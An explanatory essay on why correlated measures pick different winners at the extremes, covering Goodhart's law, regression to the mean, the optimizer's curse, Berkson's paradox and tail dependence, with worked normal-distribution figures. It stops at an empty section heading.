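# Why correlated proxies and true values diverge at the extremes of a distribution

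## What does it mean for two correlated measures to come apart at the extremes?

Two measures can correlate well across a whole population and still rank different people first. Tall people are on average better at basketball than short people, but the tallest person alive is not the best player alive. Statisticians have known about a closely related pattern, regression to the mean, since the nineteenth century. Exceptional parents, for example, tend to have children less exceptional than themselves. The name "tails come apart" is much more recent. Gregory Lewis (2014) set out the idea in *Why the tails come apart*, posted on the online forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. The tails of a distribution are its thin ends, where the rare very high and very low scores lie. Divergence there matters to anyone who has to pick the best of many candidates using a good but imperfect measurement,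 such as an employer with a test or a donor with estimates of what each charity achieves.

Lewis's first examples come from sport. The average player in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. A fast serve helps to win tennis matches, and elite players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. Income looks similar, in that the very highest earners tend to be clever but not the cleverest. Lewis gathered these cases by eye, along with a few scatter plots (graphs with one dot per case) that he found through Google. When a reader suggested a test on randomly chosen pairs of measures, he replied that he had not got round to one. The examples therefore illustrate the pattern without showing how common it is, and the mathematical argument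 for it is firmer.

### The ellipse

The standard deviation is the usual unit for measuring how far a score lies from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about one case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. American men average roughly 5 feet 9 inches with a standard deviation near 3 inches, so the typical NBA player is a little over three standard deviations above the mean. Lewis wrote "a couple", which is too low, but his point still holds. He puts the top earners three to four standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability and much further above it in wealth, though he notes that incomes do not follow a normal curve.

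Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To calculate it, you convert each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of its measure, multiply each case's two converted scores together, and average the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1. On a scatter plot of the two measures, r = 1 means all the dots lie on one rising line, and r = 0 means a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other.

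Between those two values, the dots usually form a tilted oval cloud. Francis Galton drew the first picture of it for *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He tabulated the heights of 928 adult children against their parents' average height, smoothed the counts, and drew lines through points with equal counts. The lines formed concentric ellipses. J. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician, then derived the same shape from theory without being told that the problem concerned heredity.

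*Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013) describes the geometry using an ellipse that reaches one standard deviation either side of the mean on both axes. At its rightmost point, where the first measure is highest, the second measure is only r standard deviations above its mean. In the paper's example r is 0.75, so the rightmost point is at (1, 0.75) and, by symmetry, the highest point is at (0.75, 1). Someone who picks the rightmost point to get the highest value of the second measure therefore picks the wrong one. Larger ellipses have the same shape, so on one that reaches +4 standard deviations, the second measure is only +3 at the rightmost point. The two points coincide only when r equals 1 and the ellipse collapses into a line.

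The ellipse is a contour of equal density, like a height line on a map, and some dots fall outside any such contour. In a small sample, the bulges near the corner may also be empty, and then one dot can be highest on both measures. Filling the bulges takes more cases when the correlation is tighter. One of Lewis's plots compared grip strength with arm strength in a modest number of people, and a reader of *Why the tails come apart* noticed that the person with the strongest arm ranked fifth or sixth on grip.

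Lewis used the phrase to mean that extreme values of a predictor seldom pick out the most extreme outcomes. In the comments, he withdrew his first wording, which could be read as saying that the correlation itself weakens near the top. The correlation is weaker within any narrow range of the first measure than across the whole distribution, because restricting the range reduces the variation in that measure but leaves the variation that comes from everything else. For normal measures with r = 0.9, the correlation is about 0.65 among the top tenth on the first measure and about 0.15 among the middle tenth, where it matters less because people usually select from the top.

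### Wealth from two traits

Another reader fairly complained that the ellipse only restates the observation in geometrical terms. The divergence happens because other factors also affect the outcome, which Lewis illustrates with a toy model. Suppose that wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally, are normally distributed, and are independent of each other. In this model, more intelligence always makes a person richer, however intelligent they already are.

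Now take ten people at +4 standard deviations in intelligence. Their conscientiousness is independent of their intelligence, so we expect the group to be average in conscientiousness, probably with no one as high as +2. The most conscientious of the ten will be at about +1.5 on average, which gives the richest person in the group a total of about 5.5.

For every ten people at +4 in intelligence, Lewis guesses there are around 500 at +3. The normal curve gives between 330 and 430, depending on whether one counts people near each level or everyone above it. Among 330 people, the most conscientious stands at about +2.9, for a total of about 5.9. The richest member of this larger group is richer than the richest member of the smaller one about seven times in ten. In a population of some 300,000, large enough to hold about ten people above +4, the most intelligent person would be at about +4.6,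 while the richest would be at about +3.3 in each trait. A reader of the post worked out that a person is more than twice as likely to exceed +2 on both traits as to exceed +3 on the first and +1 on the second.

Galton had already argued that the best of all the children born to mediocre couples will probably outdo the best child of any one gifted couple, because mediocre couples are so numerous. He granted that gifted parents are far more likely than mediocre parents to have gifted children.

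A larger group with lower scores does not always contain the best performers. In the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, one reader compared the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 with the ten best among the next 100,000. He estimated that the two teams would be about equal, because the first group's advantage of about four inches in average height roughly offset the second group's hundredfold advantage in numbers. The second group would have to be another thirty times larger to be clearly better. How soon the top scorer on a measure loses first place in the outcome depends on how much the measure contributes to that outcome and how fast the number of people grows as scores fall below the top.

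The measure is still a useful guide despite this divergence. In the toy model, the average person at +4 is a full unit richer than the average person at +3. Someone who knows only intelligence scores and must bet on one person to be the richest should bet on the most intelligent. Lewis draws the same conclusion for charities. The charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best one, but it remains the best bet because nobody knows which of the others is better. He thought the main lesson was to be less confident.

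### Too much of a good thing

Lewis considers a rival explanation before his own, the possibility that more is not always better. Great height may cause a basketball player to lose agility, focusing on the serve may lead a tennis player to neglect the rest of the game, and extremely high intelligence may carry some risk of mental illness that lowers earnings. If so, the relation between the two measures bends or reverses near the top, and a correlation computed over the whole population hides this.

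Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but he objects that the pattern appears in too many places for them to plausibly explain every case. The tallest people are not the heaviest, the fastest runners are not the best footballers, and the cleverest parents do not have the cleverest children. The toy model strengthens his objection because it has no trade-offs, yet its richest person is still not its cleverest. The pattern therefore doesn't require a trade-off, although one may still be present in a given case. Observing that the winners differ is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

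### Proxies, errors and Goodhart's law

The same structure appears whenever someone chooses by one quantity and cares about another. The proxy, U, is the measured quantity by which the chooser ranks candidates. The true value, V, is what the chooser cares about and cannot measure directly. The error, X, is the difference between them:

X = U − V, or equivalently U = V + X.

Subtracting V from U requires a common scale, such as standard deviations. In the toy model, a person at +4 in intelligence with average conscientiousness has a total of 4. Totals have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so that person is at +2.8 in wealth. With intelligence as the proxy and wealth as the true value, U is 4, V is 2.8 and X is 1.2. An example from AI is the reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score another model's outputs. Its score is U and the output's real quality is V. As *Catastrophic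 Goodhart* (2024) points out, the reward always has some error because developers fit it to data.

Selection pressure is how extreme the chosen candidates are on the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expresses it as a threshold c. The chooser accepts every candidate whose proxy score is at least c, and raising c raises the pressure. One can also express it as the top fraction accepted or the number of candidates considered. In best-of-n selection, the chooser draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

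The tendency of proxies to become less reliable under pressure is called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, held that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* credits the popular wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains why this happens, and the popular one claims too much, since a proxy can lose some accuracy and still be worth following. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes recent attempts to state the law formally, which separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the real goal from those where it does harm.

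Scott Garrabrant supplied mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and two of them correspond closely to the two explanations that Lewis weighed.

- **Regressional Goodhart** is the shortfall that arises because selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error.
- **Extremal Goodhart** is the failure that arises because the relation between proxy and true value is different at extreme proxy values.

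Garrabrant illustrates the regressional and extremal kinds with basketball. In the regressional case, a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who on Garrabrant's account is only 6 feet 3 inches. Height helps the seven-footer as much as usual, but he is unlikely to be exceptional in everything else too. In the extremal case, the usual relation between height and playing well breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also named a causal kind, in which someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and an adversarial kind, in which other people or systems exploit it for their own goals. Neither applies when someone picks from a fixed set of candidates using a measure that nobody is gaming.

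Whether the regressional kind should count as Goodhart's law is open to dispute. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) objects that the original law does not seem to be about this effect, and that a definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. This seems historically right. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, but in a bivariate normal distribution the relationship between the two measures stays the same however far out one selects, so there is no extremal failure. The regressional shortfall is present from the start, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

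## Why does the top scorer fall short even when nothing breaks?

If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, their scatter plot has the elliptical contours that Galton drew, and the regressional shortfall follows from a few lines of algebra. The top scorer then falls short only because it was selected for its high proxy score.

### How much of a high score is error

Convert U and V to standard deviations above or below their means, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation in a whole distribution, as opposed to a sample of data, usually goes by the Greek letter ρ (rho) instead of r. Jointly normal measures with correlation ρ satisfy

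V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is another normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of U. Z stands for everything that affects the true value and has nothing to do with the proxy. The first coefficient gives V the right correlation with U. The second brings the variance of V (the square of its standard deviation) up to 1, since ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1.

Among candidates with a proxy score of u, Z still averages 0, because choosing them by U doesn't affect Z. Their true values therefore average ρu, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The rest of the score, (1 − ρ)u, is their average error.

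With ρ = 0.9, candidates that score +3 on the proxy have an average true value of 2.7 and an average error of 0.3. Their true values have a standard deviation of 0.44, so about 95% fall between 1.85 and 3.55. Roughly one in four has a true value above its score, so a particular winner may not fall short even though winners do on average. Each further unit of proxy score adds an average of 0.9 units of true value and 0.1 of error, whether the candidate is at +1 or +5.

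### The best of n candidates

Applying this to best-of-n selection requires the winner's expected proxy score. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the standard derivation in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x, and f(x) the corresponding density. The highest of n independent scores is at most x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x). The mean of the highest score is then the integral of x n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) over all x. For normal scores, this integral has to be computed numerically unless n is very small. Multiplying this mean by ρ gives the winner's expected true value.

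| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected proxy score | Expected true value, ρ = 0.9 | Shortfall, ρ = 0.9 | Expected true value, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.39 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 | 2.43 |

The shortfall roughly doubles between 100 candidates and a million, but the true value remains 90% of the proxy score throughout. For large n, the winner's expected score approaches √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the shortfall grows approximately as (1 − ρ)√(2 ln n). This approximation is somewhat high at ordinary sizes, giving 3.72 for the best of 1,000 and 5.26 for the best of a million. The expected shortfall grows so slowly that a chooser with 1,000 candidates would need about ten billion to double it.

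The same column also shows how much the chooser loses by not seeing V. In standard units V has the same distribution as U, so choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by true value would also yield 3.24 on average. Choosing by a proxy with ρ = 0.9 yields 2.92. With ρ = 0.5, which would be a respectable correlation in much of social science, the chooser gets only half of 3.24.

### The angle between two measures

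Lewis made a mistake on this point in *Why the tails come apart*, where he offered a geometrical account of the shortfall alongside the ellipse. Subtracting the mean from each set of scores for N people leaves two lists of N numbers, and each list can be treated as an arrow in N-dimensional space. If the two measures are closely related, the arrows point in nearly the same direction. To predict the outcome from the factor, one moves along the factor's arrow and multiplies the distance by the cosine of the angle between the arrows. That cosine is never more than 1, so the prediction is never more extreme than the score.

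This is all correct, but Lewis took the cosine to be R², the square of the correlation, which is the share of one measure's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. He concluded that with an R² of 0.5 the arrows are 60 degrees apart and a score of +4 predicts an outcome of only +2. As a reader of the post pointed out, the cosine is the correlation itself, r. Both equal the sum of the products of the paired scores divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. An R² of 0.5 means r = 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees, so a score of +4 predicts an outcome of about +2.83. Only about one person in 430 exceeds +2.83, while one in 44 exceeds +2.

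Lewis's toy model, in which intelligence accounts for half the variance in wealth, gives the same +2.8. The correction doesn't affect his more general claim that the gap between score and prediction grows in proportion to the score.

R² does have a proper place in the subject, which may be how the confusion arose. Suppose that the proxy is an estimate of the true value in the true value's own units, such as dollars or lives saved, and that it equals the true value plus independent noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case in general. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them, which is zero if the two are independent. Among candidates above a very high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

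m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With independent errors, the multiplier is a/(a + b), which equals ρ². In the toy model, intelligence supplies half the variance of the total, so someone whose total is 4 has an expected intelligence of 2. Rescaling both measures to a standard deviation of 1 makes the error negatively correlated with the true value, and the multiplier becomes ρ.

Changing the proxy's units changes the size of the shortfall but not the expected true value. With ρ = 0.9 and independent noise, the raw proxy varies more widely than the true value, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.60 in the true value's units. Multiplying by 0.81 gives an expected true value of 2.92, the same as in the table, but the shortfall is now 0.68 instead of 0.32. The table's shortfall is smaller because standardising the proxy removes part of the exaggeration. Someone who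 takes a raw estimate at face value should expect the larger shortfall.

### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart. All three terms refer to selection on a noisy score, but they come from different fields and emphasize different consequences.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be closer to average on a second. If pupils sit two versions of an exam and the results correlate at 0.8, those who scored +2 the first time average +1.6 the second time, and those who scored −2 average −1.6. A school that gave the bottom group extra lessons between the two exams could easily credit the lessons with an improvement that would have happened anyway. The effect also runs backwards, so pupils who score +2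 on the second exam averaged only +1.6 on the first, even though the second exam could not have influenced the first. The overall spread of scores stays the same because other pupils move out to the extremes as the earlier ones move in.

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes the winner's curse, the suggestion that the winner of a sealed-bid auction will often receive something worth less than the price paid. Earlier researchers had applied the idea to oil leases, stock market investments and baseball players. When firms bid on a tract of land that holds the same amount of oil whoever buys it, each firm estimates what the oil is worth, and the most optimistic firm tends to bid the most. If ten firms bid their full estimates, and the estimates are correct on average with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million,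 the winner will overpay by $15.4 million on average. With four firms the figure is $10.3 million. A firm therefore has to bid below its own estimate to break even, and further below it when it has more rivals. When contractors compete to supply something at the lowest price, the winner has probably underestimated the cost.

### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker with no rivals is subject to the same effect. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name. Their first example has three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 and recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with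 four, and 1.54 with ten.

The last of these is also the best-of-10 score in the table above. In Smith and Winkler's example, the options all have the same true value, so their estimates differ only because of error, and the winner's entire lead is error. This is best-of-n selection with a correlation of zero, which they call, in a sense, the worst possible case. When the options differ in true value, the best one is more likely to win because of that value, and the winner's estimate is less exaggerated.

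"The Optimizer's Curse" originally understated the disappointment that remains when the options differ in true value. It reported a simulation of three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but the program contained an error. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the results in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" after a consultant, Tim Nieman, alerted them. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. The curse therefore fades much more slowly as the options move apart than the paper had suggested. Ben-Haim still reproduced the old numbers in 2019.

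The curse does not depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates, meaning that for each option the estimate would equal the true value on average if one could repeat the analysis many times. Let the subscript c mark the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term averages zero over all the ways the estimates might have turned out, because b is the same option every time and so its estimate is unbiased. The first term, the error in the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

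Many people find this surprising, because an average of unbiased estimates should be unbiased too. *The optimizer's curse*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), explains the bias with a decision tree, a diagram in which uncertain events alternate with choices. An analyst estimates the value of both options at every choice, assumes that the decision-maker will take the better one, and averages the resulting values over the whole tree. The result is too high. One puzzled reader realized that the chosen option is itself random, because it depends on the same noisy estimates used to value it. Averaging over many choices does not cancel the errors, because taking the higher of two estimates favors overestimates at every choice.

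Errors that the options share do less to inflate the top estimate. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate exceeds the truth by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average error is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the analyst always picks an option whose estimate is one unit too high. Real analyses often resemble the second case to some extent. Several plans for developing an oil field, for instance, may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. A mistake in that estimate makes every plan look better or worse without favouring any of them.

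### The correlation inside a selected group

Selection also changes the correlation that one observes afterwards. It is weaker among the accepted candidates, as in any narrow range of scores, because U varies less there while Z varies as much as before. If s is the standard deviation of the proxy inside the group, the correlation there is

ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²).

For normal measures with ρ = 0.9, this gives the following values.

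| Group selected on the proxy | Standard deviation of the proxy in the group | Correlation with true value in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Top millionth | 0.19 | 0.36 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation in the normal case goes to zero as the selected fraction shrinks, though "extremely slowly". Their formula describes the limit and is too crude for everyday fractions. With ρ = 0.9, it gives 0.91 for the top 1%, which is higher than the correlation in the whole population. But the correlation does fall as the fraction shrinks, and the table also shows that it falls slowly.

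El-Mhamdi and Hoang count the normal case as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi later put it in a separate category, "benign", because the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit even as the correlation goes to zero. "Benign" is the better description because the proxy still works. The correlation is low because proxy scores vary little within the selected group, so they can account for little of the variation in true value. But the chooser cares about how much true value an extra unit of proxy score brings, and that is 0.9 in the top millionth, as it is everywhere else.

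Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider errors that depend on the true value, assuming that the true value varies more than the error does. If the error tends to be low when the true value is high, candidates above a given threshold have a higher average true value than they would with independent errors, but the correlation between proxy and true value among them is lower. Someone who judged the proxy by that correlation would therefore rate it lower even though it selected better candidates on average.

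### Berkson's paradox

A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that a correlation can also change sign in a selected group. If you draw a line that slopes down to the right across the top right corner of a scatter plot and keep only the dots above it, those dots usually show a negative correlation, even when the whole cloud slopes upwards. This is Berkson's paradox, which arises when people enter a group by having enough of two things combined, so those with less of one must have more of the other. Another reader gave the example of the SAT, the American college admission test. Mathematics and verbal scores correlate positively across all students, but he had heard that they correlate negatively within any one college, because a college tends to admit students with similar totals.

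In Lewis's toy model, intelligence and conscientiousness are uncorrelated in the population, but among the richest 1% their correlation is −0.82. A researcher who studied only that group might wrongly conclude that more intelligent people are generally less conscientious.

The paradox applies to proxies because the proxy score U is the sum of the true value V and the error X. Selecting for a high score means selecting for a high total, and among candidates with nearly the same total, those with the largest errors have the lowest true values. For example, if errors are independent of the true value and ρ = 0.9, the correlation between true value and error is zero in the whole population but −0.75 in the top 1% on the proxy.

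If the proxy and the true value are normally distributed and positively correlated, selecting on the proxy alone weakens the correlation but never reverses it. The same is true if one keeps only the cases above a separate cutoff on each measure. One reader made an interactive plot with a correlation of about 0.3 and reported that it was often negative in the upper right corner, but this must be chance, since few dots fall there. A real reversal requires selection on some combination of the two, which is common in practice. Professional basketball teams, for example, choose players on both height and skill, so a short player has to be exceptionally skilled to get in. Height may therefore look useless or even harmful among professionals, although it helps every one of them. So a weak or negative correlation among the winners doesn't show that the proxy was a poor way to choose them.

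### Why the top scorer remains the best bet

The top scorer is still the best bet for any positive ρ, as Lewis advises, because the expected true value, ρu, then rises with the proxy score. Every candidate's true value has the same spread around its expected value, so the top scorer is also more likely than any other candidate to exceed any given standard. With ρ = 0.9, a candidate at 3.2 has a higher true value than one at 2.9 about two times in three. Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, where the curse makes estimates too optimistic but does not make the decisions bad. Garrabrant calls the regressional kind "by far the most benign" of his four.

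This conclusion depends on the proxy being equally accurate for every candidate. Suppose two charities come from the same normal population with a mean of zero. The first has an estimate of 3 with a ρ² of 0.5, and the second has an estimate of 2 with a ρ² of 0.9. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 1.8, so the charity with the lower estimate is the better choice. When accuracy varies, the chooser has to correct the estimates before ranking them.

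When the proxy is equally accurate for every candidate, considering more candidates also keeps raising the winner's expected true value, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. At ρ = 0.9, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.87, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.55. The gain never reaches zero as long as the errors are normal.

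## How often do both measures pick the same winner?

When the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, the candidate with the highest proxy score is less likely to have the highest true value in a larger pool. This is because the highest true value in the pool rises faster with pool size than the true value of the top scorer does.

### From two candidates to a million

With two candidates, the proxy picks the better one whenever the difference between their proxy scores has the same sign as the difference between their true values. For jointly normal measures these two differences also have correlation ρ, and the two arrows from the previous section, whose angle has cosine ρ, give the chance that their signs agree. Draw the difference between the candidates as a third arrow pointing in a random direction in the same plane. The signs disagree when the third arrow points forwards along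 one measure and backwards along the other. The share of directions in which that happens is the angle divided by 180 degrees. With ρ = 0.9 the angle is 25.8 degrees, so the measures disagree 14% of the time and agree 86% of the time. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* gave the general formula for agreement,

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. It doesn't extend to larger pools in any simple way, but numerical integration gives the chance for jointly normal measures of any size of pool.

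| Candidates (n) | Chance of a shared winner, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0036 | 0.21 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses simulation to find the correlation at which two measures have an even chance of picking the same winner. That correlation is 0.78 for 10 candidates, 0.90 for 67 and 0.92 for 193. Another commenter on Lewis's post ran simulations and concluded that the winners coincide more than half the time once the correlation exceeds 0.95. That threshold is about right for 1,000 candidates, but with a million, a correlation of 0.95 gives a 36% chance.

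When the proxy's winner isn't the best candidate, it usually comes close. At ρ = 0.9, the top scorer among 1,000 typically ranks about second in true value, and the top scorer among a million about seventh, which is a much higher percentile. As the pool grows, the top scorer's expected true value, ρ times its score, rises without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed percentile. One of Lewis's readers correctly conjectured that the top scorer becomes ever more certain to fall within any fixed top percentage of outcomes, though Lewis replied, after trying it in software, that the percentile seemed to stay about the same.

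Gwern draws two practical lessons. First, the fact that the best person on one measure isn't the best on another shows very little about whether the first matters to the second, since even measures with a correlation of 0.9999 will have different winners in a large enough pool. Second, requiring candidates to come first on several traits at once will tend to exclude the best all-round candidate, who may come first on none of them.

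### Sibuya's theorem

Sibuya (1960) showed in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* that, for normal measures with any correlation ρ below 1, the chance of a shared winner goes to zero as the pool grows without limit.

His condition concerns thresholds. Take everyone in the top 1% on the proxy, and ask what share of them are also in the top 1% on the true value. Then do the same for the top 0.1%, the top 0.01%, and so on. The limit of this share is the coefficient of tail dependence, usually written χ (chi):

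χ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(V is above its q-quantile, given that U is above its q-quantile),

where the q-quantile is the value that a fraction q of the population falls below. If χ is zero, statisticians call the two measures asymptotically independent. de Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, a review of the field, credit Sibuya with showing that normal measures have χ = 0 unless they are perfectly correlated. The link to shared winners is that a candidate who comes first on both measures has to be in roughly the top 1/n on both. About one candidate in the pool reaches that level on the proxy, and the chance that this candidate also reaches it on the true value shrinks towards χ.

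When ρ = 0.9, 54% of the top 1% on one measure are also in the top 1% on the other. This share falls to 44% for the top 0.1% and 26% for the top millionth. It approaches zero as the cutoff gets stricter, but no real pool is large enough to bring it close to zero.

The definition of χ uses only quantiles, so χ depends only on ranks. Statisticians use a copula to separate this part of a relationship from the shape of each measure's distribution. A copula describes how two sets of scores are related after every score is replaced with its percentile. Squaring everyone's income, or taking its logarithm, changes the distribution of incomes and usually changes the correlation with another measure, but it doesn't change the copula or who has the highest income. The chance that both measures pick the same winner is therefore a property of the copula.

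### How fast the agreement fades

The rate of the fall follows from a rough calculation. If both measures exceed some high level u, their sum exceeds 2u. The sum of two standard normal measures with correlation ρ has variance 2(1 + ρ), so the chance of this is roughly exp(−u²/(1 + ρ)). The chance that a single measure exceeds u is roughly exp(−u²/2). Now choose u so that about one candidate in n exceeds it on a single measure, which makes exp(−u²/2) about 1/n. The chance that a given candidate exceeds it on both is then about n to the power −2/(1 + ρ). There are n candidates, so the expected number who do so is about

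n × n^(−2/(1+ρ)) = n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

The chance of a shared winner falls at this rate, apart from factors that vary only as powers of ln n. The same exponent can be derived from χ̄, a second coefficient in de Carvalho and Ramos that compares the logarithms of the single and joint probabilities. χ̄ distinguishes between pairs of measures that all have χ = 0, and for normal measures it equals ρ.

For ρ = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold larger pool cuts the chance that both measures pick the same winner by more than half. For ρ = 0.9, the exponent is −0.053, which alone gives a cut of only 11%. Logarithmic factors raise that to about 18% for each tenfold increase between a thousand and a million candidates.

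As the number of candidates grows, correlation multiplies the chance of a shared winner by a larger factor. In the table, at ρ = 0.5, a shared winner is 44 times as likely as it would be for unrelated measures when there are 1,000 candidates, and about 3,600 times as likely when there are a million. A comment under *Why the tails come apart* incorrectly says that the chance falls to 1/n, the rate for unrelated measures, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* repeats this. The mistake seems to come from reading too much into the term "asymptotically independent". Sibuya's result establishes that the chance goes to zero, but not that it falls as fast as 1/n.

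Gwern's essay supports the claim with an exact formula for the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula, not the normal one. At this copula's strongest setting, the chance of a shared winner among n candidates is 2/(n + 1). For two candidates that is 2/3, the same as for normal measures with ρ = 0.5. But the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula has much weaker dependence in its upper tail. When p is small, the fraction of its population in the top p on both measures is about 2p², only twice what independence would give. With 1,000 candidates the formula gives 0.002, while normal measures with ρ = 0.5 give 0.044. In the essay's own simulations, at a correlation of about 0.25, both copulas give 0.58 with two candidates, but with 20 the normal copula gives 0.111 and the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula gives 0.077. The essay also calls a shared winner among a million candidates "near-impossible" even at a correlation of 0.95, but the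 chance is better than one in three.

### When the extremes arrive together

None of this makes coming apart a law. It holds for the normal copula, and other copulas with the same correlation behave differently.

The Student-t distribution is the standard counterexample. To construct it, draw a jointly normal pair with correlation ρ and divide both numbers by the same random quantity, which is usually near 1 but occasionally close to zero. A small divisor throws both numbers far out at once. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often that happens, with low values making it more common. The coefficient of tail dependence is

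χ = 2 T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T(x) is the probability that a single Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.9, χ is about 0.63. However extreme the threshold, 63% of those who pass it on the proxy also pass it on the true value. The chance of a shared winner levels off at about 0.54 and stays there for a pool of any size. Even with ρ = 0, χ is still 0.08, so two uncorrelated measures can have extremes that tend to coincide.

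A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* found a case in which a larger pool makes agreement more likely. He drew a factor from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or standard deviation, and added normally distributed noise to get the outcome. The highest factor value nearly always produced the highest outcome. Lewis ran the code and found that the noise had a standard deviation of 1 while the factor ranged over several orders of magnitude, so the scatter plot was practically a straight line.

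Half of all Cauchy values lie between −1 and 1, where the noise matters a lot and the correlation between factor and outcome is only about 0.46. Across the whole distribution the correlation is undefined, because its formula needs a standard deviation and a Cauchy distribution doesn't have one. But among 1,000 values the largest is typically in the hundreds, and the runner-up is usually too far behind for noise of size 1 to close the gap. The value with the highest factor therefore also has the highest outcome more than 99% of the time. As the commenter guessed, this chance approaches 1 as the pool grows, because the typical gap between the top two values grows in proportion to the size of the pool. The result depends on the noise having lighter tails than the factor, and the next section covers the opposite case.

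Financial markets are the usual real example. Another of Lewis's commenters observed that different sectors move largely independently in ordinary times and collapse together in a crisis. Lewis wondered whether the sectors had been correlated all along and the narrow range of ordinary returns hid it. That could explain part of the pattern, since correlations do look weaker within a narrow range. It can't explain all of it if the dependence persists at ever more extreme losses, because under a normal distribution with constant correlation, joint extremes would become rarer relative to single ones. Someone replying in the thread suggested that sectors collapse together because most links between lenders and borrowers run through the same financial sector, so trouble there reaches everyone. The financial sector would then play the same role as the shared divisor in the Student-t construction.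 Still, de Carvalho and Ramos note that real data are often asymptotically independent, so tail dependence needs evidence in each case too.

### Arnold Schwarzenegger

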